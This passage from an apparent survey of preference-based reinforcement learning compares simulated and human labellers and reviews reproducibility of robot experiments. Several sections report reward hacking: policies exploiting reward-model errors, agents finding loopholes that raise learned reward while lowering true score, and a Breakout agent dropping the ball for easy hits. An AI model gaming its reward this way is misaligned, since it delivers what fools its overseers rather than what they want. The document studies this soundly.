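| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
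| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People departed from the rule in about a quarter of their choices even when the relevant number was on the screen. Training them worked about as well as showing the number. Changing the question moved people ten points towards choosing by summed reward but had no useful effect on whether they chose by regret. In a second follow-up, where tunnels sent the van to random places, new wording produced no significant shift towards the intended rule. The significance tests treat labels as independent although each person gave about 50, so the results from groups of nine or ten people are less certain than their p-values suggest.

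When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another, the regret group did not shift. The researchers suspect fatigue. That group found it harder to focus than the summed-reward group, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. The control group was also already at 72.9%, which left less room for improvement. People could follow the summed-reward rule without believing in it. They rated how often they agreed with it at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who had learned the regret rule.

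After training in summed reward, people followed the rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from their labels often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to comparisons between clips of equal length, which leave the reward's zero point undetermined. Pairs that include a route that ended early do determine it, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included one.

The number of people excluded from the data may matter as much as the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 participants from the training study and 33 of 60 from the question study for failing comprehension or attention checks. The percentages in the table therefore describe only people who understood the game. Simulated teachers also leave out misunderstandings of the game, whatever their mistake rate.

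### Errors that repeat, drift and disagree

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's return as a guide for unclear cases, but in one kind of comparison most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues give an example but don't report how often this happened. This differs from an accidental wrong choice because people who dislike a certain movement will mark it down every time it appears, and more labels will only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

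Labellers' limited view of the task has the same effect. Kaufmann and colleagues' paper on real human feedback cites a case in which labellers could not judge depth in a flat video, and the learned reward did not capture the intended behaviour. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit such errors, since it earns reward for anything that looks right. B-Pref's mistakes are equally likely on every pair, so the policy has no consistent error to exploit.

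People also change their standards as the learner changes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that trainers' praise or criticism of a decision depended partly on the learner's current behaviour. A trainer might praise a beginner's wobbly first step but would not praise the same step a week later. A reward model that pools these judgements receives contradictory scores for the same action. MacGlashan and colleagues instead treat feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

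Changing standards probably affect comparisons less than ratings, since the person judges both clips together. The B-Pref thresholds imitate a small part of this effect, because ties and skips depend on the current policy, but they never make the clip with the higher return the worse one. Changing standards can also help. Christiano and colleagues sometimes got better results from people than from error-free labels, and Kaufmann and colleagues think this is likely because people reward progress towards a goal before the task reward does.

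Fatigue is harder to quantify. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured it in reinforcement learning, though survey researchers had found that answers change markedly late in a long questionnaire. Tired people also take shortcuts, such as giving the same answer repeatedly. In online training, fatigue matters more than a constant error rate would, because people label the policy's most advanced behaviour last.

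People take seconds to minutes to answer, and this delay can disrupt training because the policy keeps training on an outdated reward model in the meantime. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a single labeller disrupted the run by departing from the usual schedule. A simulated teacher answers at once, so a method that needs fresh labels at fixed intervals may perform better in simulation than with people.

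Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Ziegler and colleagues in which the researchers and their hired labellers agreed on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarization task. The researchers agreed among themselves on 60% of a small sample. Labellers chose the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. These language tasks have no clear right answer, and people should agree much more often about whether a robot has fallen over. But a simulation with one task reward has a single correct ranking, while some of the apparent noise in real labels may come from people wanting different things.

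### What a wrong model of the teacher costs

Every reward-learning method assumes some model of the teacher, and every such model is wrong to some degree. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) proved that even small errors in the model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if those errors are chosen adversarially. But they also proved that, under further conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

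Their work concerns rewards inferred from a person's behaviour, but the reasoning carries over to comparisons. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̂ the parameters that the algorithm recovers from unlimited labels. Let q be the person's real choice probabilities and p the probabilities that the assumed model gives for the true reward. The mismatch between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the extra average penalty that the model pays for its wrong probabilities. Then

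$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The main condition is that the average penalty is strongly convex in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards by at least c in every direction. Moving from θ* to θ̂ then lowers the penalty by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. No reward can lower it by more than the divergence, which is the difference between the penalty at θ* and the penalty of a perfect forecast of the person. Combining these two bounds gives the formula.

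In the example with returns of 3 and 2, the gap between the returns can be treated as the only parameter. The curvature at a gap of 1 is 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ 0.197, so 2/c is about 10. A 10% mistake rate causes a divergence of about 0.0053. By the formula, the error in the gap is at most 0.23. The gap actually changes from 1 to 0.78, an error of 0.22.

The guarantee weakens quickly as choices become nearly certain. At a gap of 5, the curvature is 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. If a person prefers one clip 99.9% of the time, the implied gap is 6.9, and at 99.99% it is 9.2, so changing fewer than one answer in a thousand raises the inferred gap by a third. The guarantee fails completely if no comparison tests some part of the reward. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't test where the reward's zero lies, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula gives no limit.

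Whether people meet the conditions depends partly on which questions the experimenter asks. A set of questions that includes close comparisons, clips of different lengths and every feature that matters keeps c away from zero. But people tire and disagree more on close comparisons, so raising c may also raise the divergence.

The size of the model error is a bigger worry. A summed-reward rule predicts only 49% to 60% of people's choices, and when the error is that large, a bound proportional to it guarantees little. A regret-based rule does better but still mispredicts more than a quarter of the choices.

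People have no reason to arrange their errors adversarially, but training can still bring the outcome closer to the worst case. It pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, including behaviour that consistently fooled the labellers. The theorem limits the error in the reward's parameters, but not the harm a policy can do by exploiting that error.

### Questions to ask about a paper's teacher

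1. What share of the labels did the noise change? A percentage, such as Kim and colleagues' 16% and 28%, is easier to compare across papers than β. If a paper gives only β, multiply it by a typical difference between returns and work out the error rate from the formula.
2. Do errors fall at random, or repeatedly on the same kind of behaviour? Success with random errors is weak evidence that a method can cope with a blind spot or a shared dislike.
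3. Could a person see what the task reward measures? Look for terms such as motor torque, exact speed or distance in depth.
4. Do the clips stop halfway through the task? If so, rerun the experiment with a teacher that goes by regret, which is possible in any benchmark where the best obtainable return is known or can be estimated.
5. Does the reward model assume the same formula that generated the labels? Such a test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. A second teacher with a different formula is a harder test.
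6. How long would a person need? B-Pref's robot-arm tasks used up to 20,000 labels, which would take 17 to 28 hours at Christiano and colleagues' pace of three to five seconds each, without breaks.
7. Does the ranking of methods hold across several teachers? If method A beats method B with 10% of labels reversed but loses with ties or short-sighted choices, the simulation can't settle which to use with people.

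## What changed when people replaced simulated teachers

An experimenter can find out how much a simulated teacher's faults matter by running the same training twice, once with labels from a program and once with labels from people, and comparing the resulting policies. At least six papers from 2017 to 2026 make this comparison, and all six use simulated bodies or video games. They score the policies by task reward, except that one paper uses success rates for its robot-arm tasks. The simulated teachers make no errors, so the results don't show whether B-Pref's noisy teachers would have predicted the human results better.

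### The first comparisons, on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran their method on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels each, and again with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels, which came from a program. On most tasks, 700 human labels were as useful as somewhere between 350 and 700 simulated ones. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as or slightly worse than 5,500 simulated labels, and often about as well as 3,300.

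Human teachers clearly did better than the simulated one on two tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run to the right. Labellers were told to look first for a robot standing upright, and the robot learned faster from their feedback than from the task reward, even though that reward already included a bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, an untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it first succeeded.

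In the puzzle game Q*bert, by contrast, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were too confusing for people to judge.

The results for single tasks are unreliable because each human result comes from one training run, and scores in reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run. The simulated results average five runs for the robots and three for the games, but a difference between human and simulated teachers on one task could still be luck. One of the researchers also did the labelling for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

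The labellers' instructions probably made the human labels more like the program's. For the one-legged Hopper, the main criterion was moving to the right, with the robot's height used to break ties, which comes close to describing a task reward in words. Labellers were also asked to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which steers them towards judging by summed reward, as the program does, rather than by the quality of the robot's decisions. Users without such instructions may differ more from a simulated teacher.

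In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. Their agent first imitated an expert's recorded games and then learned from up to 6,800 labels. Labels from people worked better than the program's labels only in the shooting game Beamrider. They worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the others.

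With the new algorithm, human labels no longer beat simulated labels on Enduro. Simulated labels alone took the agent to about 1,600 points, compared with 0 for the 2017 algorithm. The earlier human advantage therefore seems to have depended on a weakness in the 2017 algorithm, which could not discover how to overtake by itself.

### Slips and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues also investigated why policies trained on human labels scored lower than those trained on simulated labels. With simulated labels, a policy can score badly because the reward model fits the labels poorly or because the policy fails to maximize the learned reward. With human labels, it can also score badly because the people labeling make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

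The researchers' human labellers had made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, so the researchers added mistakes to the simulated labels to measure their effect. Mistakes at the human rate made little difference in most games, but they seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

Slips therefore don't explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong, where the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, and it sometimes rewarded the agent for letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge the labellers penalized deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. These labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where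 the agent kept repeating a useless behaviour instead of exploring.

Giving credit for apparent progress helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. Tests with a simulated teacher that bases its feedback only on the score would not reveal either effect.

Extra labels correct only random slips, so the 2017 exchange rate is useful only when slips cause most of the shortfall. But the effects of slips are not always easy to separate from those of a different goal. In Pong, the agent that learned from people improved considerably with more labels, even though Ibarz and colleagues attributed its poor score to a different goal.

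Slower labelling may have contributed too. The program labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training. People labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so the agent spent much longer training on outdated rewards. The researchers did not test how much this delay mattered.

### A comparison with 2,033 raters

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) had far more human participants than any of the other five papers. The experiment used one simulated two-legged robot and three tasks: standing, walking and running.

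1. The robot explored for 10,000 steps without any information about the task, so the first clips were the same for all three tasks.
2. The program picked 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed.
3. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs with a majority for "cannot tell".
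4. The reward model trained on 100 of the labelled pairs, and the policy trained on the reward model for 20,000 steps.
5. After ten rounds, at step 190,000, labelling stopped. The policy went on training until step 500,000.

A second set of policies learned from an error-free simulated teacher on the same schedule, and a third trained directly on the task reward. About 280,000 answers came from 2,033 people in 46 countries. At Christiano and colleagues' pace of three to five seconds per answer, those answers would have taken 230 to 390 hours, and they produced 3,000 training labels.

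The table shows how often human and simulated labels matched in the first round, and how well the policies did at each stage. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much task reward as one trained directly on that reward for just as long. Each cell gives the human result first, then the simulated one.

| Measure | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels, first round | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
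| Score after the first round only | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average score up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average score after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels produced better results than the program's on all three tasks, although the two sets of labels often differed. Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain the advantage. The first clips show mostly aimless movement, and the crowd often called them equal, while the program always chose a winner. This fits B-Pref's finding that a teacher who calls ties can be more useful than an error-free one who never does.

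Ties also lower the matching figures, because every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. With a figure of 0.58, the other 42% of comparisons include both ties and cases where people picked the wrong clip.

The early lead is less impressive than it looks because the policies had barely begun to learn. A score of 1.01 on the running task after so little training may only mean that both policies were equally poor.

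The two teachers produced nearly equal scores up to the last round of labels. But scores varied widely in this period, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.28, so ten runs could easily have been too few to detect a difference of 0.1. After the last round, the simulated teacher's policies scored higher on every task, with by far the largest gap on standing.

### Why the gap opened at the end

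Metcalf and colleagues found that agreement among their raters rose during training, which fits poorly with their conclusion that people become less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, went from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The conclusion is plausible, since two nearly perfect walks are hard to tell apart, but raters who found the task harder should have agreed less.

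Agreement between people's labels and the program's also doesn't fit well with the idea that worse labels caused the gap. In the last rounds, agreement fell for walking but rose slightly for standing and running. Worse labels should therefore have made the gap largest for walking, but it was 0.11 for walking and 0.35 for standing.

The experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that the policy exploited errors in the reward model. The gap opened just when labelling stopped. The reward model was then frozen, and the policy trained for 310,000 steps with no one correcting those errors. Ibarz and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they froze good reward models and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward and lowered the true score. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation while labelling continued.

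Metcalf and colleagues froze the simulated teacher's reward model at the same point, and its policies kept improving. So a frozen model can be good enough, but the human one may have contained more errors for the policies to exploit. Collecting a few more rounds of human labels after step 190,000 would help separate the two explanations. If the extra labels closed the gap, the main problem was that labelling stopped too early.

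### What the scores leave out

The task reward both generates the simulated labels and scores the policies, so the simulated labels follow the same standard as the evaluation. If people want something slightly different, a policy that gives them exactly what they want will lose points. The score of 0.61 on standing may mean that the crowd taught the robot to stand badly, or that it taught a posture that people accept but the task reward scores lower. Asking people to compare the two final policies would have shown which, but Metcalf and colleagues report only the task reward.

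This bias always favours the simulated teacher, so the cases where people still did better, such as Ant, Enduro and Beamrider, are more convincing than the cases where they did worse.

The walking task shows that the score can also miss a failure. The policy that learned to "walk" from people in fact ran, with both feet off the ground at once. The problem was visible on video, but such policies still averaged 0.80 after the last round. The raters may have followed their instructions exactly. Metcalf and colleagues took the walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, whose guide for a similar robot put moving to the right first and height second, and did not require a foot on the ground.

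The human teacher in this study was also unusually reliable, because each label was the majority view of 50 people. If each person had a 60% chance of picking the better of two clips, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Voting removes many random errors, but not errors that most people share. Most projects have one or two people per label, so they should expect many more random errors than Metcalf and colleagues had.

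Keeping only the labels on which people agree does not help either. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random. On walking, the random pairs scored 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the pairs with the most agreement and 0.49 for those with the least. Random pairs also scored highest on standing, and on running they scored close to the pairs with the most agreement. One possible reason is that people agree most on obvious comparisons, from which the reward model learns little about close ones.

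Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated teachers to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Human and simulated teachers gave nearly equal results only while labels were still coming in, whereas papers usually report the score at the end of training. Testing which parts of a method matter also requires comparing several versions of it, and the study tested only one learning method.

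### Whether the same method still wins

Methods keep their simulated ranking if replacing simulated teachers with people lowers every method's performance by about the same amount. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the drop for a single method ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the task. If the drop varies as much between methods, even a large lead in simulation could disappear.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods with simulated and human teachers. The paper's own method, DPPO, trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then moves the policy towards the actions in the preferred clips, without fitting a reward model. The other two use a reward model called Preference Transformer, followed by an offline learning algorithm, either IQL or CQL. The table shows the average scores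 with human labels, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

| Tasks | DPPO | Preference Transformer + IQL | Preference Transformer + CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and hopping datasets | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Two kitchen datasets | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about as well as with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse. The order of their average scores stayed the same, with DPPO first and the CQL version last. An and colleagues published the scripted results only as a chart, so it is hard to say how much further behind the CQL version fell.

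The drop is surprising in two ways. First, the scripted teacher gave the worse result, so a researcher who had tested only with scripted labels would have been too pessimistic about the CQL version. Second, the change of teacher mattered only for the CQL version, even though the IQL version uses the same kind of reward model and differs in the algorithm that trains the policy. The effect of switching teachers can therefore depend on parts of the system that are not trained directly on the labels.

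Results on some individual datasets also differ from the averages. With human labels, DPPO came second on three of the six walking and hopping datasets, by less than two points each time. The researchers themselves provided the labels for at least two of these datasets.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares two methods that learn from ratings. The older method, RbRL, assigns each rating class a fixed band of returns and pushes every clip's predicted return towards the middle of its band. The new method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalizes the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

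In simulation, a program sorted clips into equal-sized classes by their true return. R4 learned faster or reached a higher return than RbRL on all three tasks. Eight people then rated clips from two tasks, Reacher and Hopper, and R4 again outperformed RbRL on both. R4's average return was −27.7 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for RbRL.

The human ratings differed greatly from the program's. Participants chose their own number of classes and used between 4 and 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Encouragingly, R4 still won, and on Reacher it did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

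However, letting people choose the number of classes may have helped R4. In the paper's simulated tests, RbRL got worse when the number of classes changed, while R4 stayed stable. The difference might have been smaller if everyone had been made to use the number of classes that suits RbRL. Real users vary in how they use a scale, so this is a fair advantage for R4 if the final product lets them choose.

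The evidence that the ranking carried over is limited. Reacher is the only task in both the simulated and the human comparison of R4 with RbRL. The paper also compares R4 with three methods that learn from preferences, but only with simulated feedback. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI, including three in reinforcement learning. Seven people rated clips for Reacher, but the published significance test for that task is consistent with five data points per method, so its p-value of 0.0047 is hard to interpret.

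### A close average with one large drop

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests only one method, VOTP, with both simulated and human teachers, but reports scores for each dataset. VOTP normally starts with ten labelled pairs per dataset and copies their labels to 10,000 or 50,000 unlabelled pairs based on the clips' visual similarity, as measured by a pretrained video model. The human labels came from a public collection for the hopping and walking datasets, and from four people without a robotics background for the robot-arm tasks. In the table, the scores for the four robot-arm tasks, from door-open to sweep-into, are success rates in per cent.

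| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Best null reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 67.8 | 104.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 72.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 | 109.9 |
| door-open | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| drawer-open | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 83.2 |
| plate-slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| sweep-into | 57.6 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
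| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | | |

The published comparison gives the wrong spread for the scripted score on sweep-into. It lists 57.6 ± 5.4, the same as for plate-slide, but the paper's main results give 57.6 ± 7.4. The score itself and both averages are correct.

Five of the seven scores moved by less than four points and rose slightly on balance, so the whole fall in the average comes from the two walker2d datasets. On walker2d-medium-expert, the policy scored 100.7 with every reward set to zero, about ten points more than with the reward learned from people. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only five runs, with standard deviations of 7 or 8 points. On the other six datasets, the human labels clearly beat the best null reward, so the similar results from human and simulated teachers there don't just mean that the labels were irrelevant.

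People's judgements alone probably don't explain the drop. An and colleagues used 100 human labels from the same public collection, and two of their methods scored 108.6 and 109.8 on walker2d-medium-expert. VOTP started with only ten labels, so it may have copied one or two unusual judgements to thousands of other pairs. If so, the drop reflects a weakness in learning from very few human labels, and tests with error-free labels would miss it.

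On another dataset, hopper-medium-replay, the paper reports that scripted labels were ineffective for all the methods tested, even in large numbers. The main comparison therefore uses human labels for this dataset, and VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 from the true reward. The same comparison lists 91.3 for a baseline that the paper describes as learning from many scripted labels. That score is hard to reconcile with scripted labels being ineffective, unless this run also used human labels.

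### How much the comparisons support

The table puts the six papers side by side. The gap is the result with people compared with the result from the simulated teacher.

| Study | Simulated teacher | People | Gap in level | Did the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Prefers the higher return | Contractors; a researcher on two tasks | Labels worth half as much to equally much on most robot tasks; better on Ant and Enduro | One method tested |
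| Ibarz and colleagues | Prefers the higher game score | Contractors | Worse in three of nine games, better in one | One method tested with people |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Prefers the higher return | 2,033 raters, 50 per pair | Near zero during labelling, then 0.07 to 0.35 lower | One method tested |
| An and colleagues | Prefers the higher return | Public labels and the researchers' own | Small for two methods; the third did much better with people | Yes, for the averages of three methods |
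| *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Prefers the higher return | Public labels and four participants | 3.1 points lower on average, 17.3 at worst | One method tested |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* | Rates clips by return | Eight participants | Slightly lower on Reacher | Yes, for two methods on one shared task |

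Only two of the six papers tested several methods with both simulated and human teachers. In each paper, the methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of teacher, but this is weak evidence. One paper compared three methods and the other compared two, so unrelated rankings would match one time in six in the first, one time in two in the second, and one time in twelve in both. The winner was also the paper's own new method each time, and researchers are less likely to publish a new method that loses when people give the labels.

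Large leads are more likely than small ones to hold when people replace simulated teachers. With human labels, DPPO led by 11 points on the walking and hopping datasets and by almost 28 on the pen datasets. It led in the overall average with both human and scripted labels. Many papers claim much smaller improvements. Changing the teacher shifted VOTP's score on a single dataset by up to 17 points, and shifted the score in Metcalf and colleagues' standing task by 35% of the true-reward score. A lead of two or three points with a simulated teacher is therefore a poor reason to prefer one method for use with people.

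## Whether robot experiments give the same result twice

The comparisons of human and simulated teachers all used simulated bodies or video games. It helps to know how well one physical experiment predicts the next before asking whether a simulated result will hold on a physical robot. If a policy succeeds in 40% of real trials on Monday and 70% on Tuesday, no simulator can match both figures. Random variation in the real test therefore limits how accurate any simulated test can appear.

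### Three kinds of repeat

Researchers use three similar words for repeating an experiment. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues, 2019) defines them by who repeats the experiment and what they use.

| Term | Team | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same | Same |
| Reproducibility | Different | Same, including code, data and environment |
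| Replicability | Different | Different, because the new team lacks some of the original code, data or environment |

The Association for Computing Machinery then used the last two terms the other way round, so it is safer to check what a team repeated than to rely on the term it used.

A team can also repeat only part of an experiment. Retesting the same trained policy shows how much results vary from test to test. Training a new policy and testing it also shows how much they vary from one training run to another, but takes far more robot time.

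### Three hundred hours with one robot arm

Lynnerup and colleagues repeated the training, starting from a 2018 benchmark by Mahmood and colleagues. In the benchmark, an industrial arm called the UR5 moves two of its joints to bring its wrist to a randomly chosen point. The hand-written reward, −d + exp(−100d²), rises as the distance d to the target shrinks.

Mahmood and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of training settings. Lynnerup and colleagues then took the five best for each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, and ran each combination ten times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, which here were the initial network, the targets and the actions tried. The 100 runs took 300 hours of robot time.

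Lynnerup and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on the real arm with one seed and identical settings. The first seven runs were similar and the last three diverged. In the manufacturer's simulator, which uses the same controller software, all ten runs stayed close together. They suspect that delayed sensor readings on the real arm caused the divergence. The arm also stopped after every four runs because its control software lost a connection. They never found out why, and restarted the controller after each trial.

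The table gives the average return for each combination of settings, with 95% confidence intervals for the reruns. Each algorithm's combinations are numbered separately, in the order of the original ranking.

| Settings | TRPO, original | TRPO, reruns | PPO, original | PPO, reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158.6 | 135.8 (127–145) | 176.6 | 137.1 (117–158) |
| 2 | 138.6 | 139.7 (128–153) | 150.3 | 86.5 (58–115) |
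| 3 | 131.4 | 112.4 (91–135) | 137.9 | 90.1 (64–118) |
| 4 | 123.5 | 98.0 (93–103) | 137.3 | 119.4 (108–130) |
| 5 | 122.6 | 106.6 (96–119) | 136.1 | 82.4 (63–104) |

In the reruns, nine of the ten scores were lower than in the original work, one of them by 42%, and the ranking of the five settings changed for both PPO and TRPO. Averaged over the settings, PPO scored higher in the original work, 148 to 135, but TRPO scored higher in the reruns, 118 to 103.

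Part of the fall probably comes from how the settings were chosen. The best five of 30 noisy scores will include some that were high by luck, and those will tend to drop in a rerun. The same thing happens whenever a developer tries many versions of a method on a robot and reports the best.

Lynnerup and colleagues tested whether their reruns could plausibly have produced the original scores. They fitted six probability curves to the results for each setting, which gave 60 tests, and they report that 55 ruled out the original score (their table shows 54). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the six curves for each setting describe the same ten runs. The curves also describe averages of ten runs, but they treat each original score as a single run. Single runs vary about three times as much as averages of ten. When the standard deviation of single runs is estimated from the published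 intervals, only TRPO's fourth setting has an original score more than two standard deviations above the rerun average.

They conclude only that one run does not represent the range of an algorithm's performance, and they don't dismiss the original work as irreproducible. They could not get the original experiment code for legal reasons, so their study was a replication by their own definitions. They also admit that they did not preset their own seeds, and they left out one PPO run that failed for unknown reasons.

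### What chance does to a success rate

Most robot studies report a success rate instead of a return, and a success rate from a few trials is imprecise even if nothing about the robot or the room changes. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate p in n trials, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

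If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. For a second policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the interval runs from 30% to 70%. The 20-point gap between the two success rates could easily be due to chance. Measuring a 70% success rate to within about 5 points either way takes roughly 320 trials.

Few physical studies run that many trials for each task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 for each fine-tuned policy and task, with paid full-time operators. A policy that succeeded in 13 of the 25 has a success rate of 52%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

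The formula assumes that trials are independent and conditions stay the same. If the lighting shifts or a part wears out between two tests, the results can differ by more than the interval indicates.

### Testing the same policy again

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three trained policies in three separate rounds. Each round had ten trials on each of 18 physical tasks, such as stacking bowls and inserting tubes. The standard deviation of the overall success rate across rounds was between 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

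The spread is this small partly because the policies nearly always failed, which left little room for their results to vary. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the three policies succeeded in 12.8%, 7.2% and 4.4% of trials. If a policy had a 50% chance of success on every task, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.7 points over 180 trials.

Results on single tasks varied much more. On the task of storing an object in a safe, the best policy's success rate had a standard deviation of 23.1 points across three rounds of ten trials. Two of the rounds must therefore have had the same success rate, and the third must have differed by 40 points. A study that ran only one round could have reported either rate.

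Chen and colleagues used the same trained policies and a standard reset procedure in every round. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which someone with no experience of the benchmark followed the instructions to build a second rig at another location. The rig costs about $1,050 and consists of a small arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box. The builder matches the two rigs by lining up the live camera picture with a reference image and calibrating the arm's joints to a common scale.

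The researchers then ran the same four policies on both rigs, with five trials per task. Familiar tasks resemble the training demonstrations, and altered tasks differ from them in some way, such as an object's colour.

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original → new rig | Altered tasks, original → new rig |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% → 32% | 20% → 20% |
| SmolVLA | 40% → 44% | 60% → 53% |
| π0 | 56% → 48% | 67% → 60% |
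| π0.5 | 72% → 68% | 73% → 67% |
| Average | 49% → 48% | 55% → 50% |

The policies ranked in the same order on both rigs, and no policy's success rate changed by more than 8 points. This is encouraging, but the averages for familiar tasks come from only 100 trials on each rig, so a true difference of more than 10 points could have gone unnoticed. Huang and colleagues also repeated only eight of the 18 task versions, those with the highest success rates on the original rig. Leaving out tasks that nearly always failed was reasonable, since agreement on failure would have been uninformative, but it means the result covers only the easier tasks. The same research group also ran both rigs.

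*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) uses the same model of arm at a larger scale, with 2,518 scored trials of seven policies on 12 tasks. The trials took place on three stations in one room. Each task ran on only one station for all seven policies. This makes the comparison between policies fairer, but it means the results don't show whether nominally identical stations give the same success rates.

Its list of uncontrolled factors shows how conditions can change during a long study. Some objects wore down, including a carton and the velcro on a cable. Operators decided when to stop a failing trial. On one station, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except one. A problem that affects only some policies can change their ranking as well as their measured performance.

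### Scenes, testers and test design

The choice of scene can matter as much as the choice of robot. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate random arrangements of doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf. Any laboratory can rebuild an arrangement from its seed. The team ran 568 trials in Germany and Switzerland with two robots, a Spot and a Stretch 3.

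Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch 64%, averaged over all the scenes. Across subsets of scenes, Spot's rate ranged from 65% to 100% and Stretch's from 51% to 71%. A researcher who tested Spot on its worst subset and Stretch on its best would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

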